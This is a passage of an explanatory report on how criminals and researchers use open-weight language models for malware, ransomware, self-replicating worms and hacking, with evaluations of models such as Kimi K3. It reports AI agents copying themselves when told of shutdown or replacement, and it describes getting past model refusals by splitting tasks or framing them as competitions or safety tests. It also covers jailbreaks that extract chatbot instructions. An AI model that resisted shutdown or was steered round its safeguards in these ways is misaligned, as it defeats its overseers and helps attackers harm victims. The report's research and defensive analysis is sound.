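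That August the programmer told Krebs on Security (2023), a site that investigates cybercrime, that money wasn't his motive and that about 200 customers had paid. WormGPT would have taken in €12,000 if each had bought one month at the lowest price, or €110,000 if each had bought a year, not counting any private installations. Those figures are before computing costs and any pay for the other coders, who by his account did about two-thirds of the work.

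He advertised WormGPT as a tool that "lets you do all sorts of illegal stuff". He also told a forum user that malware written with it would almost certainly get past most antivirus programs. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that he claimed to have fine-tuned GPT-J on confidential data about malware. The data allegedly included malicious code, descriptions of how to exploit software flaws, and templates for phishing emails.

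There is little independent evidence of how good WormGPT was. The email security company SlashNext asked it for a message to pressure an account manager into paying a false invoice. SlashNext called the result "remarkably persuasive", according to The Record's *By criminals, for criminals*. Two readers who commented on the Krebs interview thought the same email had the usual warning signs of a scam. The programmer said that WormGPT was no different from other uncensored models, or from ChatGPT with a jailbreak, except that it had a large dataset. The security company Sophos found that many people on criminal forums were also sceptical of such tools.

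By August he had begun to add restrictions. He said WormGPT no longer answered questions about murder, kidnapping, drug trafficking, ransomware or financial crime, and that he was working on blocking false-invoice emails. Although he had built WormGPT on an open-weight model, he could restrict it because most customers used a service he ran and had no copy of the weights, which gave him the same control over them that OpenAI has over its users. He also kept telling forum users that WormGPT would write malware, so it is unclear how serious he was about the restrictions.

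WormGPT closed on 8 August 2023, the day the interview appeared. Its makers blamed the media attention.

### Later products called WormGPT

Trend Micro's *Surging Hype* describes criminal shops that sold three supposed versions of WormGPT after the original product ended, and other sellers have used the name since. Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, got access to two chatbots sold under it, both on the messaging service Telegram, and used jailbreaks to make them reveal their hidden instructions.

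One of them was a front end for Grok, xAI's commercial model. Its seller had instructed Grok to play an unrestricted character and ignore its guardrails. Simonovich extracted these instructions, and a few days later he got a different set in which the seller had tried to stop the chatbot from disclosing its instructions.

The other chatbot seems to have used Mixtral, an open-weight model by Mistral AI. Its instructions were not to answer as the standard Mixtral model, and it gave technical details that fit Mixtral's design. Models' descriptions of themselves are often wrong, as the guesses about CopyCop's model showed, but instructions that name the model are better evidence. Simonovich thinks the seller probably also fine-tuned it on criminal material. He does not establish where it ran. The seller could have rented Mixtral from a hosting company, which could then have cut off the service.

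Unit 42 examined two more products, WormGPT 4 and KawaiiGPT. WormGPT 4 went on sale around 27 September 2025, and its makers would neither confirm nor deny training their own model. KawaiiGPT is a free program that Unit 42 set up in less than five minutes. Its maker presents it as a custom-built model, but his Telegram update mentions work involving Grok and Claude, which suggests that at least part of it may depend on commercial services.

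| Product | First seen | Model behind it | Open weights? | Price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WormGPT | 2023 | GPT-J | yes | €60–100 a month |
| WormGPT by "xzin0vich" | October 2024 | Mixtral, very probably | yes | subscription or single payment |
| WormGPT by "keanu" | February 2025 | Grok | no | not reported |
| KawaiiGPT | July 2025 | undisclosed | unknown | free |
| WormGPT 4 | September 2025 | undisclosed | unknown | $50 a month, $220 for life |

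WormGPT 4 supplied a working script and a ransom note when Unit 42 asked it for a program to lock all the PDF files on a Windows computer. Unit 42 calls tools like this a new baseline for digital risk, but it also describes the script as rudimentary, and it sells protection against such attacks.

WormGPT 4 appears to be a small business. A year of access costs $175, less than a third of the original WormGPT's price in 2023. Its Telegram channel had 571 subscribers, so even if all of them had bought lifetime access, the makers would have earned about $126,000. Many subscribers were probably just curious, and some were presumably researchers. KawaiiGPT is free, and its maker claims it has more than 500 registered users.

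### Whether criminals need open weights

The version of WormGPT built on Grok shows that a seller can offer a criminal chatbot without open weights. Abnormal AI says in *What Happened to WormGPT and What Are Cybercriminals Using Now?* that few true successors to WormGPT have appeared, because criminals mostly misuse services such as ChatGPT and Claude. The company, which sells email security, gives no count to support this. But the explanation is plausible, since the best closed models are more capable than a small open model and criminals don't need their own hardware to run them.

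The most serious case also involved a closed model. In August 2025 Anthropic revealed that a criminal had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data and extort money from at least 17 organisations, including health care providers, emergency services and religious institutions. CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’* quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude helped break into networks and chose which data to take and how to word the demands.

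So not all criminals need open weights. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that open weights matter to criminals who must not lose access to their model. xAI can close the account behind a Grok chatbot at any time, leaving the chatbot's customers without the service they paid for, whereas nobody can withdraw a copy of Mixtral from a seller's own machine. CopyCop's operators accepted clumsier text to get the same kind of independence.

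The known cases also give a biased picture of which models criminals use. Anthropic found the extortion campaign because the criminal's requests passed through its servers. If the same person had run an open-weight model at home, investigators might never have learned that the attack involved AI. Closed models would therefore dominate the public record even if criminals used both kinds equally often.

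### The discovery of PromptLock

On 26 August 2025 the security company ESET reported what it called the "first known AI-powered ransomware", which it named PromptLock. Ransomware locks or steals a victim's files so that an attacker can demand payment. ESET's researchers had found PromptLock on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files to check them with many antivirus programs. According to Infosecurity Magazine, PromptLock sent requests to gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models, and ran the code that the model wrote in reply.

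ESET said from the start that it had not seen PromptLock in an attack and that the program was probably a proof of concept or unfinished work. Much of the news coverage still treated it as a criminal tool already in circulation. ESET knew only that someone in the United States had uploaded the file.

Two days later, ESET learned that PromptLock came from NYU's engineering school, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. Md Raz, a doctoral student and the lead author of the team's paper, told CyberScoop that the team had uploaded the program during final testing. None of the major antivirus products had flagged it. In a follow-up reported by The Hacker News (2025), ESET described PromptLock as a proof of concept from an academic study but maintained that it was the first known case of AI-powered ransomware, which is true if a laboratory prototype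 counts as a case.

Raz called the mix-up lucky because it got people talking about defences. It also shows how hard it can be to infer a maker's intentions from a file. Skilled researchers had the whole program and still could not tell whether a criminal or a university had written it.

### How the prototype performed

Ordinary ransomware contains finished malicious code. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that instead contains instructions in plain English, which a language model turns into code once the program is on the victim's computer. Once started, the program runs without human direction. It surveys the computer, picks out valuable files, then steals, locks or destroys them, and finally writes a ransom note.

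The researchers tested it with both gpt-oss models on a personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller, running it ten times in each setting. Each time, they hid ten sensitive files among several hundred ordinary ones. The table gives the results as percentages.

| | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of sensitive files found, all settings | 69 | 63 |
| Share found on the industrial controller | 48 | 38 |
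| Runs that read the files' contents, by setting | 10–40 | 90–100 |
| Runs that stole files (personal computer) | 70 | 50 |
| Runs that locked files (company server) | 90 | 80 |
| Runs that destroyed files (controller) | 100 | 90 |

These numbers show that the method works in a laboratory, but some of the success rates look too high. According to the text, a run passed the file-finding stage only if the model found all ten sensitive files. Yet the larger model passed that stage in 90% to 100% of runs while finding, on average, less than 70% of the files.

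The larger model was more capable but also refused more often. It frequently declined to read out private files, citing its policies. The attack still continued because the later stages needed only the list of files, though the ransom note was less personal. Raz and colleagues used the models as OpenAI had released them, with their safety training intact and no special jailbreak. Each request covered only one part of the attack and looked like legitimate work, so the model never received the whole plan. An attacker who used an abliterated copy would probably have met fewer refusals, but the prototype mostly succeeded without one.

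When the smaller model wrote the code for locking files, it followed the intended method correctly in only one of eight successful runs. Raz and colleagues think an attacker could work around most of the errors, but in rare cases the errors might make the files impossible to recover, which would give victims less reason to pay. The larger model made no such mistakes.

No two runs produced identical code, which makes the attack harder for antivirus programs to recognise from earlier examples. In a closely monitored run, the program also caused little of the heavy disk activity that often reveals ransomware. But it had to contact a language model throughout the attack. The researchers suggest that companies control which AI services their computers can reach, watch for access to sensitive files and plant decoy files that no honest user would open.

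Raz and colleagues chose open-weight models partly because a commercial provider might have blocked their requests or closed their account. They estimate that a complete attack would cost about $0.70 at the prices OpenAI charged for GPT-5, and say that smaller open-weight models could reduce this to zero. The computer that runs the model would still cost money. They argue that such low costs would let criminals attack small victims who were previously not worth the effort.

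However, the model's cost was probably never the main obstacle. At $0.70 a run, one ransom of $500 would pay for 714 runs. The study assumes that the program is already on the victim's machine, and it leaves out spreading through a network, negotiating and collecting the payment. A criminal's income depends on those steps, so the prototype provides good evidence about the software's cost but very little about profit.

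### Agents that pay for themselves

PromptLock needed someone to build it, place it on a computer and supply a payment address. A more autonomous agent might earn money, rent its own computers and keep going without anyone's help. In 2024 METR described a danger of this kind, which it called rogue replication. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, summarise it as autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. An agent that funded itself would have to do four things:

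1. Obtain a computer that can run the model.
2. Earn revenue.
3. Spend the revenue on more computers.
4. Resist attempts to shut it down.

There is good laboratory evidence for the first step. Air and colleagues at Palisade Research had agents break into a vulnerable server and set up a working copy of a model there. Excluding attempts that ended in a refusal, the open-weight Qwen3.6-27B succeeded 33% of the time and the closed Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 81% of the time. Claude installed a copy of Qwen because it has no access to its own weights. Each server had one easy flaw and no defences, so real servers should be harder to break into.

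Hijacking a computer would also let the agent skip the second and third steps. But few computers have a graphics processor as powerful as the one that even the smaller Qwen model ran on in these tests, and the owner of an expensive machine is likely to notice someone else using it.

There is no comparable evidence for the second step. The New York prototype used open-weight models and wrote ransom notes, but nobody paid a ransom. The Claude Code campaign was meant to make real money, but a person ran it using a closed model. Neither case involved an agent that found a source of income, kept it and covered its own costs.

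The evidence on the third step is indirect. RepliBench, a set of tests that Black and colleagues published in 2025, covers obtaining resources, copying weights, installing a model and staying in operation. The closed model Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks when it had ten tries at each task. Air and colleagues point out that RepliBench scores these skills separately. An agent that succeeds at each step half the time will rarely complete a long sequence. With four steps and independent failures, it would complete the sequence about 6% of the time.

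Open weights make the most difference to the fourth step. An agent built on a closed model stops working when the developer closes the account, but one with its own copy of an open-weight model can keep running without its developer's approval. Stopping a group of such agents would require finding and disabling every copy. Air and colleagues describe tests in which some models tried to copy themselves when put under pressure or told they would be replaced, but attempting this in a test falls far short of surviving a determined effort to remove them.

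Developers now give this danger less weight in their release decisions. Air and colleagues report that OpenAI has moved autonomous replication from the tracked category of its Preparedness Framework to a research category, so it can no longer delay a release. Anthropic has dropped it from the thresholds for its stricter ASL-3 safeguards.

### When an agent would break even

Suppose an agent rents one graphics processor and does small jobs online, such as writing product descriptions. Its daily profit is

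profit = *n* × *p* × *R* − *C*

where *n* is the number of jobs it attempts per day, *p* is the share for which it gets paid, *R* is the payment per job and *C* is the daily rent. All the numbers here are assumptions for illustration. With a rent of $48 a day, 40 attempts, $12 per job and payment for 10% of attempts, the agent earns $48 and exactly breaks even.

The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others the same.

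| Assumption | Low value | Daily profit | High value | Daily profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rent | $24 | $24 | $96 | −$48 |
| Attempts per day | 20 | −$24 | 80 | $48 |
| Payment per job | $6 | −$24 | $24 | $48 |
| Share of attempts paid | 0.5% | −$45.60 | 50% | $192 |

Doubling the number of attempts, the payment or the share of attempts that end in payment would have the same effect on the result. Most of the uncertainty comes from that share, which could plausibly differ by a factor of 100. Hosting companies publish their rents and customers say what they will pay, so those numbers are probably right to within about a factor of two.

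That share also depends on more than the model's ability. The agent has to find a customer, do the job properly and collect the money. If it succeeds at these steps 25%, 50% and 80% of the time, it gets paid for 10% of attempts. A better model that completed 90% of its jobs would raise this to 18% and make a profit of $38.40 a day. But if customers distrusted new accounts and hired the agent only 2% of the time, even the better model would lose about $41 a day. Identity checks on job sites and payment services could therefore do more to stop such an agent than a modest gap in ability between open and closed models.

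At $38.40 a day, the agent would need five to six weeks to save a month's rent for a second processor to run a copy of itself. Its copies would compete with it for the same customers, so income per copy would probably fall.

Fraud and extortion can bring in larger payments. Raz and colleagues cite an average ransom of more than $2 million by 2025, enough to rent the agent's processor for over a century. An extortion agent could therefore fail almost every time and still make a profit. However, that average covers only victims who paid, many of them large organisations that gangs had chosen carefully. The agent would still need to break in, persuade someone to pay, and use the ransom to cover its rent without losing the money first. Nobody has measured how often an open-weight model can do all of that.

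A criminal who earns money with an agent can pay for its servers, handle identity checks and step in when it gets stuck, so the agent doesn't need to fund itself. In the near term, a partly autonomous agent with a human owner is therefore a more likely threat than one that funds itself entirely.

### Money that criminals have actually earned

Evidence of real income is scarce. WormGPT's sales in 2023 are the clearest example tied to an open-weight model, but the only evidence for them is the seller's own claims, and the money came from selling a tool to criminals. We don't know whether those customers earned anything with it. OODA Loop's *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real* reports ransom demands of more than $500,000 in the Claude Code case, but demands don't prove that anyone paid.

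None of these investigations documents criminal income from an open-weight model in 2026. That is weak evidence that no such income exists, because most of them date from 2025 or earlier, and Air and colleagues measured hacking and copying, not earning money. Criminals who run private models also have good reason to keep quiet about them. A convincing case that someone had earned money this way would need records of payments from victims together with the model or its logs, perhaps from a computer that police had seized.

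## Spreading payloads with the Toronto worm

PromptLock's makers put their ransomware on the victim's computer themselves. A real attacker needs a way to get it there, such as a worm, which is malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine. Each copy can carry a payload, the code that does the damage, for example by stealing passwords or locking files.

A conventional worm contains prewritten code for exploiting one or a few software flaws. It searches a network for machines with one of those flaws, breaks in and starts a copy of itself, which then does the same. In 2017 the WannaCry worm locked hundreds of thousands of computers within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. Such a worm is fast, but it can use only the attacks its author built in. Code that exploits an old version of Windows can't break into a camera, even one whose password is "admin", and the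 worm stops spreading once people have patched the flaws it exploits.

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) replaced a worm's built-in attacks with a language model. The prototype came mainly from the University of Toronto, and they made it public in June 2026. It examines each machine it reaches, identifies likely flaws, writes an attack, and tries something else if the attack fails. If a patch fixes one flaw, the worm can look for another.

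Researchers had already used the term "AI worm" for a message that tricked AI email assistants into forwarding it. The Toronto worm instead used a model to plan its attacks.

### A small model with a lot of help

The team used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single data-centre graphics processor. The worm worked without any fine-tuning or weight edits such as abliteration. Open weights still helped, because the model could run on machines where no AI company could monitor it or switch it off.

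A model of this size hacks poorly on its own. It repeats failed attacks, loses track of passwords it has found and makes coding mistakes. Guan and colleagues compensated with scaffolding that split the attack into stages, kept notes, looked up published information about security flaws and used ready-made tools for routine jobs. They argue that tests of a model's abilities should therefore include scaffolding, and they criticise OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss for relying mainly on fine-tuning.

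Most computers can't run the model, so the researchers designed the worm to install it on infected machines that had a suitable graphics processor. Copies of the worm on weaker devices, such as cameras, would send prompts to the model on those machines.

### Seven days on a network of 33 machines

The researchers built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, office computers and smart devices. They planted at least one weakness in each machine, chosen from catalogues of documented software flaws and mistakes, such as default passwords, that real attackers exploit. In each of 15 runs, they released one copy of the worm and left it alone for seven days.

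On average, the worm identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained administrator control of 23.1 of the network's 33 machines (70%) and started working copies on 20.4 (62%). The longest chains reached seven generations of copies. The paper describes the 23.1 machines as 73.8% of the network, but that percentage is 23.1 divided by the 31.3 vulnerabilities.

Individual attempts failed much more often. The worm identified the planted weakness in 82% of attempts but took control in only 44%. Once it had control, it installed a copy 88% of the time. In 66% of the failed break-ins, the model chose a suitable attack but wrote faulty code, with mistakes such as mismatched quotation marks. In another 25%, it identified the type of weakness but couldn't find the vulnerable component. The worm was worst at attacking websites and Windows machines and at using stolen passwords, with average success rates of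 34% to 49%.

The worm made up for many of these failures by trying again. The rates imply that about 39% of attempts ended with a working copy, and five independent attempts at that rate would produce at least one working copy 92% of the time. But some machines were harder to infect than others, and the spread slowed as only the harder ones remained.

Guan and colleagues also tested the worm on three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. It took full control in 41 of 67 attempts, or 61%. The model didn't have to discover these flaws. For two of them, the scaffolding gave it a document with publicly available instructions, and it succeeded in 28 of 40 attempts. This is still worrying because a small, older model can use new instructions soon after they appear, which could leave people less time to install a patch than the months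 WannaCry's victims had.

Because the worm sometimes rewrote its own code after a failure, the researchers didn't rely on its logs alone and independently checked which machines it had taken over. They also put the containment barriers outside the virtual machines, where the worm couldn't alter them.

### Whether an infection costs nothing

Guan and colleagues say each additional infection costs the attacker nothing, because the worm runs on stolen computing power. Conventional worms also cost almost nothing per victim. Tailored attacks at that price would be new, because tailoring one has usually taken a skilled person a lot of time.

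The main experiment did not test this directly. The team had 30 graphics processors and wanted to run several networks at once, so a shared pool of processors ran the model for every copy of the worm. Five of the 33 machines counted as having a graphics processor. When the worm captured one of these, it started extra copies of itself but did not install the model. In a separate test with real processors attached, it installed the model and started a copy in 68.8% of 32 attempts. Each part of the claim therefore has some support, but the worm did not run entirely on stolen computing power in any of the 15 runs. The researchers acknowledge that a worm starting with a single processor might spread more slowly.

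Whether a worm could sustain itself depends on how many new graphics processors it gains from each one it has. As a rough model, that number is

*r* = *n* × *s* × *q*

where *n* is the number of machines the worm takes over with one processor's help before losing it, *s* is the share of machines with a suitable processor, and *q* is the chance of installing the model on such a machine. If *r* is above 1, the worm's computing power grows, and if *r* is below 1, it runs out. With *q* at 0.688 and the test network's share of 5 in 33, the worm would need to take over about 10 machines per processor. If only one machine in a hundred had a suitable processor, it would need about 145.

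An attacker could also rent the computing power. Air and colleagues estimate that a suitable processor rents for $1 to $2 an hour. If a seven-day run needed one to five of them, it would cost $168 to $1,680, or about $8 to $82 for each machine that ended up with a copy. That is more than access to a cheap camera is worth, but very little compared with the value of a company's confidential data. When the targets are valuable, then, an attacker who steals computing power benefits less from avoiding the rental fee than from having no rental account that a provider could close.

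### How realistic the test was

Page (2026) reports in *You can't patch your way out of it* that not all experts saw the prototype as a reason to panic. The test conditions favoured the worm. Every machine had a weakness and could reach all the others, and none ran antivirus software or endpoint detection, which monitors a computer for suspicious behaviour.

Guan and colleagues reply that they wanted to test whether the model could reason its way through realistic weaknesses, which are common in company networks. This is a good defence of the 44% success rate, which covers only machines that have a weakness. The reply doesn't defend the 62% well, because on a real network the worm would waste time on machines it couldn't enter, and security software might stop it on some of the others.

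The prototype also did not conceal its activity. The researchers left out concealment tools to limit misuse, and they warn that an attacker could direct the same model to hide what it does. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. The worm's reliance on repeated attempts would make hiding harder, since more than half of its break-in attempts failed and each failure can leave traces for a defender to find.

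The worm was also slow, taking about five days to reach half the network, because each target required hundreds of requests to the model. Guan and colleagues say this gives defenders more time to respond, though they expect the advantage to shrink as hardware and models improve. Five days may already be fast enough to spread that far before a company notices. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion, although many of those intruders were presumably harder to notice than this worm.

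### What the researchers withheld

Guan and colleagues did not name the model or release the worm's code, and they removed details of the scaffolding and tools from the paper. They wanted to give other scientists enough evidence to judge the threat without showing criminals how to build the worm. They informed Canadian authorities before publication and are working with the university on a process for vetted researchers to request access. They also plan to publish the test network so that others can try out defences.

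The team published because they think criminals and governments are probably doing similar work and defenders need to prepare. Withholding the code makes the results harder to check, since outsiders cannot simply repeat the experiment. This seems an acceptable drawback, because the public argument depends on what kind of model the team used, not on its name.

### Other experiments on self-replication

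In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai had already studied whether open-weight models could copy themselves without hacking. They told each agent to replicate itself on the machine it was already running on. An agent built on Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in five of ten trials, and one built on Qwen2.5 72B succeeded in nine. Neither agent refused in any trial. In one failed trial, an agent suspected a conflict between programs and shut down the one running its own model.

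The team then tested 32 models in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025). This time an agent had to copy itself to a separate virtual machine, using login details the researchers supplied. Eleven models succeeded at least once in ten trials, and the best two succeeded seven times. Qwen2.5 14B, which can run on a mid-range personal computer, succeeded three times. Ten trials give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate, so the true rate for a model that succeeded seven times could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 89%.

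Pan and colleagues call self-replication a red line and warn that people could lose control of systems that can do it. They also report cases in which an agent learned of a planned shutdown and copied itself without being told to. But copying a model to another machine is ordinary system administration when someone has supplied the password, so these experiments are better evidence that models can install software than that they can escape.

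In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research added the hacking and tested whether a copy could make further copies. They gave a single instruction to Qwen3.6-27B, running on a machine in Canada. It broke into a server in the United States and installed a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the next copy to one in India, each time through a different flaw. The whole chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help.

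This run proves that a chain is possible, but not that one is likely. In repeated tests, a larger model, Qwen3.5-122B, succeeded 19% of the time on the first server, 9% on the second and 6% on the third. If the steps were independent, about one attempt in 1,000 would complete all three. However, models have improved quickly. On the first server, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded 6% of the time, while Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded 81% of the time.

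All these percentages exclude refusals. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of the time on the first server, so it produced a working copy in only 7% of all attempts. Its refusals were inconsistent, and the researchers could get past them by presenting the task as a hacking competition or a safety test. An abliterated copy would probably refuse much less often, so removing safety training could greatly increase the share of attempts that succeed, even though the Toronto team managed without removing it.

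| Experiment | Open-weight models | Help with access | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pan and colleagues, 2024 | Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 72B | already on the machine | copied themselves in 50% and 90% of trials |
| Pan and colleagues, 2025 | 32 models | login details supplied | 11 succeeded at least once, at rates of up to 70% |
| Air and colleagues, 2026 | four Qwen models | address of one vulnerable server | 0–33% on the first server, excluding refusals |
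| Guan and colleagues, 2026 | one, not named | none beyond a starting machine on the network | copies on 62% of machines after seven days |

The percentages measure different things, so they don't show which model is best. The Toronto experiment adds a search for targets and a variety of machines to what Palisade tested. In Palisade's experiment, the model transfers its own weights from one server to the next, which the main Toronto runs left out. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding vulnerable servers with a suitable graphics processor.

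Anthropic tried cheaper targets in October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, ran on a separate server and spread the far smaller Llama 3.1 8B through a network of eight simulated Android devices. It reached all eight in four of five trials, through connections the researchers had left open without a password. No other open-weight model in the test could complete these steps without GLM-5.2's help. The Toronto worm's small model may have done better because it had tools built for installing copies.

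Anthropic also ran a model across 15 real TV boxes that cost about $55 each. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (fragments of words) per second. At that speed, a 500-token answer takes 21 minutes. If one target required 300 such answers, the boxes would need about four and a half days to attack it. According to TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says*, Anthropic thinks such worms could become feasible by the end of the year.

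### Malware that attackers have used

LameHug, the best-known malware to use an open-weight model in a real attack, is much simpler than any of these prototypes. Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported it on 17 July 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “LameHug” Malware Deploys AI-Generated Commands*, it arrived in emails to government bodies that seemed to come from a ministry official. Once someone opened the attachment, the program gathered information about the computer, searched it for documents and sent them to the attackers. CERT-UA's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* links LameHug with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group controlled by Russian special services.

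LameHug got the commands for these tasks from a language model instead of containing them. It sent requests in plain English to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which ran on Hugging Face's service, and carried out the commands it got back. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), which calls the same program PromptSteal, says this was the first time Google's group had seen malware query a language model in a live operation. In April 2026, MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods, still described it as the first known case.

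The model contributed little to the attack. LameHug's requests were fixed and the commands were simple, so a programmer could have written the commands in advance. Using a model probably helped by leaving less malicious code for antivirus software to recognise. LameHug did not copy itself to other machines, and it relied on Hugging Face to run the model, which it probably accessed with stolen credentials. Hugging Face could therefore have cut it off, much as xAI could close the account behind a criminal chatbot built on Grok.

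In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group listed four other programs with new AI features. Attackers had used two of them, FruitShell and QuietVault. FruitShell contained text meant to get past AI security tools, and QuietVault used AI tools already installed on the victim's machine to search for passwords and other secrets. The group classed the other two, PromptLock and PromptFlux, as experimental. PromptFlux used Google's closed model Gemini to rewrite its own code, and tried to spread by copying itself to removable drives and shared folders. The group named an open-weight model for only one of the three programs in use, LameHug.

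Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind the PromptFlux malware. It could not have done the same to malware that ran on a downloaded model. In *AI-powered malware is here* (Axios, 2025), Billy Leonard of Google says his team worries about attackers weakening such models' guardrails, but he also cautions against alarm. Axios reports that most attackers still rely on phishing emails and stolen passwords.

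Google discovered PromptFlux by searching uploaded files for code that contacted Gemini. That search would miss a program that used its own copy of a model, but the program's size would make it conspicuous, because even a small model takes up several gigabytes.

### Defences that still work

Dividing a network into sections is probably the best single protection against a worm like the Toronto prototype. Guan and colleagues say that even basic division would have greatly limited its reach. If their network had consisted of three sealed sections of 11 machines each, a worm released in one section could have infected at most 11 machines, instead of the 20 it infected on average. A real company can't completely seal the sections of its network, but its staff can restrict the connections between them and require a fresh identity check for each request.

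*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* illustrates the value of isolation with a hypothetical outbreak among two classes of AI agent. Neither class could have kept the outbreak going alone, but because they infected each other, it grew by a factor of 1.092 per generation. Isolating the agents and stopping infections from persisting would cut the factor to 0.381, so the outbreak would soon die out.

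Patching also remains useful. Fixing one famous flaw is less effective against an adaptive worm, but the Toronto prototype used only known flaws and common mistakes, so it probably can't enter a machine that has neither. Copies of the worm shared the passwords they found, so changing stolen passwords and using a different one for each machine would block other ways in. Companies can also use similar AI agents to find their own weaknesses first, though this helps only if they fix them quickly.

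Machines with powerful graphics processors deserve extra protection, since the worm needs them to run the AI model that its other copies use. If a company blocked ordinary computers from sending requests to unapproved AI servers, inside or outside its network, copies of the worm on those computers would have no model to use.

Ordinary monitoring can catch much of the rest. The prototype left regular traces, such as unusual connections and the same password used on many machines. Copying a model is also hard to hide. In Air and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.5-122B's files came to about 119 gigabytes, which would take more than 15 minutes to send even over a fast office connection (one gigabit per second). LameHug sent no large files, but Splunk's *Analytics Story* points out that its traffic to Hugging Face would look abnormal in most companies. These signs are less helpful in companies that develop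 AI, where staff move large models and contact Hugging Face every day.

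## Kimi K3 and the distance between open and closed models

The Toronto worm used a small model from 2025. Attackers could presumably do more with an open-weight model close to the frontier (the best models of the day), which is how the Beijing company Moonshot AI described its Kimi K3. Moonshot made the model available through its own service on 16 July 2026. It published the weights on 27 July, according to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026).

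K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than 20 times as many as gpt-oss-120b. It uses only about 104 billion of them for each token, because it activates 16 of its 896 experts, which are groups of weights.

Moonshot AI claims "frontier-level performance" for K3 in its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), but concedes that the model trails Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. The table gives some of the scores from Moonshot's model card, also titled *Kimi K3*, which accompanies the weights. GLM-5.2 is Z.AI's open-weight model from June.

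| Test, with the developer's figures | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 93.5 | 92.6 | 94.1 | 91.2 |
| DeepSWE (programming) | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 46.2 |
| SWE-Marathon (long programming jobs) | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 | 13.0 |
| OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer) | 58.3 | 66.1 | 62.6 | not given |

On these figures, K3 is close to the best closed models at ordinary work. But Moonshot ran some of the tests itself, and the closed models' safeguards probably lowered a few of their scores. On SWE-Marathon, Fable 5 hit a "fallback" on 35% of tasks, which usually means a less capable model answered instead. Moonshot acknowledges this may have lowered Fable 5's score.

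### The British and American test of K3

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), government bodies that test AI models, examined K3's hacking ability before the weights came out, and published preliminary results on 23 July (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). In both main tests, K3 was well behind the leading American models but ahead of GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open-weight hacking model in June.

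The first test, ExploitBench, has 41 tasks based on recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. In each task, the model starts with a known flaw and tries to build an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. The model earns credit for each milestone it reaches, and the last is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target.

On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, while unnamed leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). These scores include partial credit, so they are not the share of flaws that a model fully exploited. K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, while the leading American models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

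In the second test, The Last Ones, a model attacks a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Some steps are harder than others, so reaching step 17 doesn't mean K3 has about half the necessary skill.

K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. Because K3 made only ten attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If it is 10%, an attacker who could start again after each failure would have a better than even chance of succeeding within seven attempts, though the failures might alert somebody, as with the Toronto worm.

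The simulated network had no defenders or security software, and its designers had built in a route for the attacker. UK AISI / CAISI therefore conclude only that K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once someone has directed it to and given it access. Moonshot's hosting of the model also limited which tests UK AISI / CAISI could run, so their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability depends on ExploitBench alone. They tested K3 before its general release, so the results are weak evidence about what a copy could do after the malicious fine-tuning that OpenAI tried on gpt-oss.

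The institutes switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability. That is the right way to judge how far K3 is from the frontier, but most criminals can't get versions without safeguards. K3's own safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack. K3 could therefore be far behind the best closed models and still be the most capable hacking model that an unvetted person could run in private. Its marginal risk in July depended more on its lead over GLM-5.2 than on its distance from the American models.

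### How to measure a capability lag

Analysts often convert a difference in scores into time. This capability lag is how long an open-weight model takes to match a closed one. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculates it as

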